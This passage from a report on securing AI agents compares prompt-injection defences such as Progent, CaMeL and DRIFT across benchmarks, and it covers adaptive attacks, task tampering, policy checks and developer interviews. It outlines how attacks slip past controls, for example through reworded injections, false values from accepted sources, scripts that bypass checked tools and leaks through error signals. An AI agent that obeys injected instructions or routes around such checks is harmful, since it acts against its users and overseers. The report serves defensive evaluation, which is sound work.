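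Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify which of these situations applies, choose controls that suit it and recognise where their own control ends. An insurer can lower the payment limit of every agent in its claims process. In a marketplace, it can do this only for its own agents and needs an agreement to restrict anyone else's. On the open internet, it may not know who runs the other agent. A company may therefore need stronger controls on its own side of an action when it has less influence over the other side.

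Industry guidance often grades agents by their independence. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses four levels, from agents that only read data to agents that start work on their own. Huang objects that this mixes up what an agent may do with how much supervision it gets, and proposes scoring the two separately:

```
risk score = data access (read 1, write 2, both 3) × independence (low 1, medium 2, high 3)
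```

The score is easy to use but leaves out severity and reversibility. An agent that reads a public calendar and writes private drafts without supervision gets a 9, the highest score. One that makes irreversible payments of 20,000 EUR, each with human approval, can get a 2, which Huang considers acceptable for most uses with standard controls. Huang advises companies to also consider the importance of the systems and the sensitivity of the data, but neither changes the score. The payments agent's low score is also misleading if the approver doesn't read the requests.

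## How well the controls hold up in tests and in use

A company that matches its controls to the risk needs to know how often each control fails. Most published attack success rates come from attacks written before the control existed. These rates measure how well the control stops those attacks, but a real attacker can study the control and look for something it misses.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

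An injection detector can score well on a fixed set of attacks by recognising their usual wording, but miss the same instruction in different words. A low attack success rate may also be due to the agent's model rather than the control. In the benchmark paper *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) write that many newer models have probably seen AgentDojo's standard attack in training.

Rewording an attack doesn't get it past a rule that checks the recipient against a list. An attacker who knows the rule has to find a harmful call the rule permits, supply a false value through a source it accepts, or influence a model that writes the policy. Attacks written before the control existed use these methods only by chance.

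Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with attacks that a language model revised over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. These are the changes in attack success for an agent using GPT-4o-mini:

- PIGuard, an injection detector: from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0%.
- DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions: from 12.6% to 33.4%.
- DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and also has a model remove suspicious instructions: from 2.6% to 6.4%.

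Five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attack. Only Progent did no worse against the revised attacks, 7.7% of which succeeded against it. CaMeL and a newer system, ROPE, check where values came from, which rewording an attack doesn't change.

The simulated attacker had no information about which defence it faced, so the test doesn't show how the controls would fare against an attacker who knew. Some of the researchers had also helped develop ROPE and DRIFT.

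### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues, who didn't develop Progent, tested it in June 2026 against an attack they had written by hand with knowledge of how it works. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the whole test three times. The table gives the average attack success:

| Setting | No control, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
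|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results don't help to assess Progent, because the agent ignored the injected instructions even without it. Leaving them out gives averages of about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The adaptive attack's lower rate may just mean that the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They used one small model and one attack template, and they didn't try computer-optimised attacks or attacks that use only calls Progent already permits. They call the result preliminary. Their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so it has an interest in the outcome.

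Protection had a price in this test. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it.

### Changing tasks and permitted tools

All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require the agent to change its plan along the way, compared with six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. For example, an agent may discover during a purchase that it needs a login code from the user's email. Li and colleagues found that controls with excellent results on AgentDojo blocked much of the work that requires such changes.

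A later benchmark, from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), tests a different weakness. In its 90 cases, an attacker tries to corrupt the user's task instead of replacing it. In one case, the user asks the agent to resolve a dispute and pay the refund listed in the order record, but the buyer's evidence gives a larger amount. The agent needs the refund tool either way, so the harm is in the amount it pays.

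The table compares the two benchmarks. The AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o, while the task-tampering figures are averages across five models. All the utility figures come from runs without attacks.

| Control | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility | Task tampering: attack success | Task tampering: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
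| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 7.0% | 88.9% |

CaMeL's low attack rates mean little here, because it completes almost no tasks and so has few chances to do harm. It turns the user's request into a fixed program, which can't add steps that the agent later discovers it needs. Progent can revise its policy, but on AgentDyn the model had to choose which tools to allow from about 33 per task, compared with 20 on AgentDojo. The model's mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

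Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the newest models, so AgentDyn is mainly evidence about lost utility. That loss can be small, since RATION reduced utility on AgentDyn by only five percentage points in its developers' own test.

In the task-tampering test, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls that agents proposed in a sample of runs with two models. Zhang and colleagues note that their benchmark gives such controls little basis for blocking calls, because the harmful calls use tools that the task needs. The result therefore doesn't contradict Progent's success against attacks that require a forbidden tool.

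DRIFT did better because it removed suspicious text before the agent read it. This filter alone reduced attack success to 6.6% and left utility at 98.0%. With it, 2.4% of attacks that told the agent what to do succeeded, compared with 12.1% of those that made a false claim about the current facts. Text filters and action rules fail in different cases, so there is reason to use both.

Agents that write shell commands pose a further problem for rules on tool calls. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to such an agent. Across five models, with 200 attack-task pairs per model, neither control measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but the result adds to the case for running such agents in a sandbox.

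### Delay, tokens and policy writing

The AgentSpec tests showed that a fixed check adds little overhead. Most of the overhead comes from using models to write policies or process untrusted text. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, agents with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. They also cite CaMeL's developers, who reported that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

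Writing policies by hand takes staff time. To test CaMeL, Zhang and colleagues had to write policies for the actions in their three settings and specify which fields in each tool's results to trust. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting. A company would have to do similar work whenever it gave an agent new tools.

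### When blocking an action helps the agent finish

Controls can also raise the share of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More*, a study from July 2026, tested this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that isn't eligible, the tool reports no error, but the database is now wrong and the task has failed. In runs without checks, 78% of the agent's failures were silent in this way.

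The researchers added four short programs that read the database before a call changes it. One checks whether a booking can be cancelled under the policy. If it can't, the program rejects the call and returns the reason to the agent. The booking is still intact, so the agent can try something else or tell the customer that it can't cancel.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the checks raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a check rejected at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could have been due to chance. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

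The checks didn't always help:

- In one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.
- The check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of the 42 cases where it blocked a call. The cancellation check was right in all 161 and accounted for most of the improvement.
- In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, although a programming error in the new checks had blocked some valid calls.
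- On BFCL, a general benchmark of tool use, the check never blocked a call in 200 tasks.
- With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but three tasks went worse because of the checks. The researchers didn't repeat this test.

The researchers wrote the checks from the airline's policy but tested them on the same tasks they had used during development. They also didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. That might have prevented some violations, but probably not those in which a customer lies about the facts. In one such task, agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts and agents without them at most once, because the cancellation check reads the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

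The airline checks enforced known rules that the task required the agent to follow, whereas Progent's model had to predict which tools a changing task would need. This difference probably explains much of why the airline checks helped agents finish their tasks and Progent hindered them.

### What developers use

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. The developers typically wrote an agent's limits into its prompt, and eight worried that agents would violate them. They also described controls outside the prompt:

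| Control | Developers who described it (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed actions, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Validation of the agent's actions or results | 14 |
| Filtering of data going in or out | 11 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
| Limits on which tools the agent has and how it uses them | 8 |
| Human approval or revision | 7 |

Some of these controls resemble the research systems. For example, one developer's agent is not allowed to combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, which is a rule on sequences. But another language model often did the validation, and some validation checked results after a tool had run. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent. One said that using a second model to check the first meant "introducing another point of failure".

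The most common complaint, from twenty-two developers, was that controls increased engineering work, which continued after release as new risks appeared. Twelve described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance, and nine mentioned time pressure. Thirteen said that mature controls didn't exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks, partly because they lacked realistic test cases.

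These counts are based on what came up in conversation, so a developer who didn't mention access control may still use it. All the participants worked for one company and had experience dealing with agents' risks, so developers elsewhere may use fewer controls.

### The failures that remain

The failures in these and the earlier tests have five main causes, and existing mechanisms deal with some much better than others.

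| Cause | Example | What helps | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing rule | A baggage check blocks correct changes | Trying rules on past tasks, searching for gaps with a solver, independent review | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Wrong label | A user pastes a stranger's text into a request, and the system trusts it as the user's own | Treating unlabelled data as untrusted, authenticating senders | Untrusted text that arrives through a trusted person |
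| Unmediated channel | A script uploads a file without using the tool that has the check | A sandbox that blocks network access by default | Leaks through permitted sites or indirect signals |
| Harm through text | A poisoned document leads to a false summary | No control on actions | Any false statement that a person then relies on |
| Permitted action used badly | The agent uses the right refund tool to pay the wrong amount | Spending limits, checks on each argument's source, approval of the exact action | False information from an accepted source |

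According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A forgotten label can therefore let an attack through as easily as a wrong one.

Isolation closes the most obvious channels that bypass the enforcement point, but some leaks don't involve sending a file. The CaMeL paper showed that an attacker could learn private information from whether the system stopped with an error. Tracking every such indirect effect of private data would make the enforcement point larger and harder to verify.

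None of the mechanisms that check actions can prevent harm done through text alone, and CaMeL explicitly excludes it from its aims. A text filter may remove some of the attacker's material first, and showing users the source of a claim may help them notice an error, but neither guarantees protection.

Zhang and colleagues suggest addressing the misuse of permitted actions by accepting each important argument only from a source authorized to set it. In the refund case, the amount could come from the order record but not from the buyer's evidence. PACT and TraceGrant already enforce such requirements, but a person or a model has to specify the right source for each task.

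For some tasks, an agent has no trusted source to consult, such as adding a meeting to the calendar because a stranger requested it by email. The usual solution is to ask the user, who may tire of checking such requests. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem, because nobody has worked out which of them a control can make safe.
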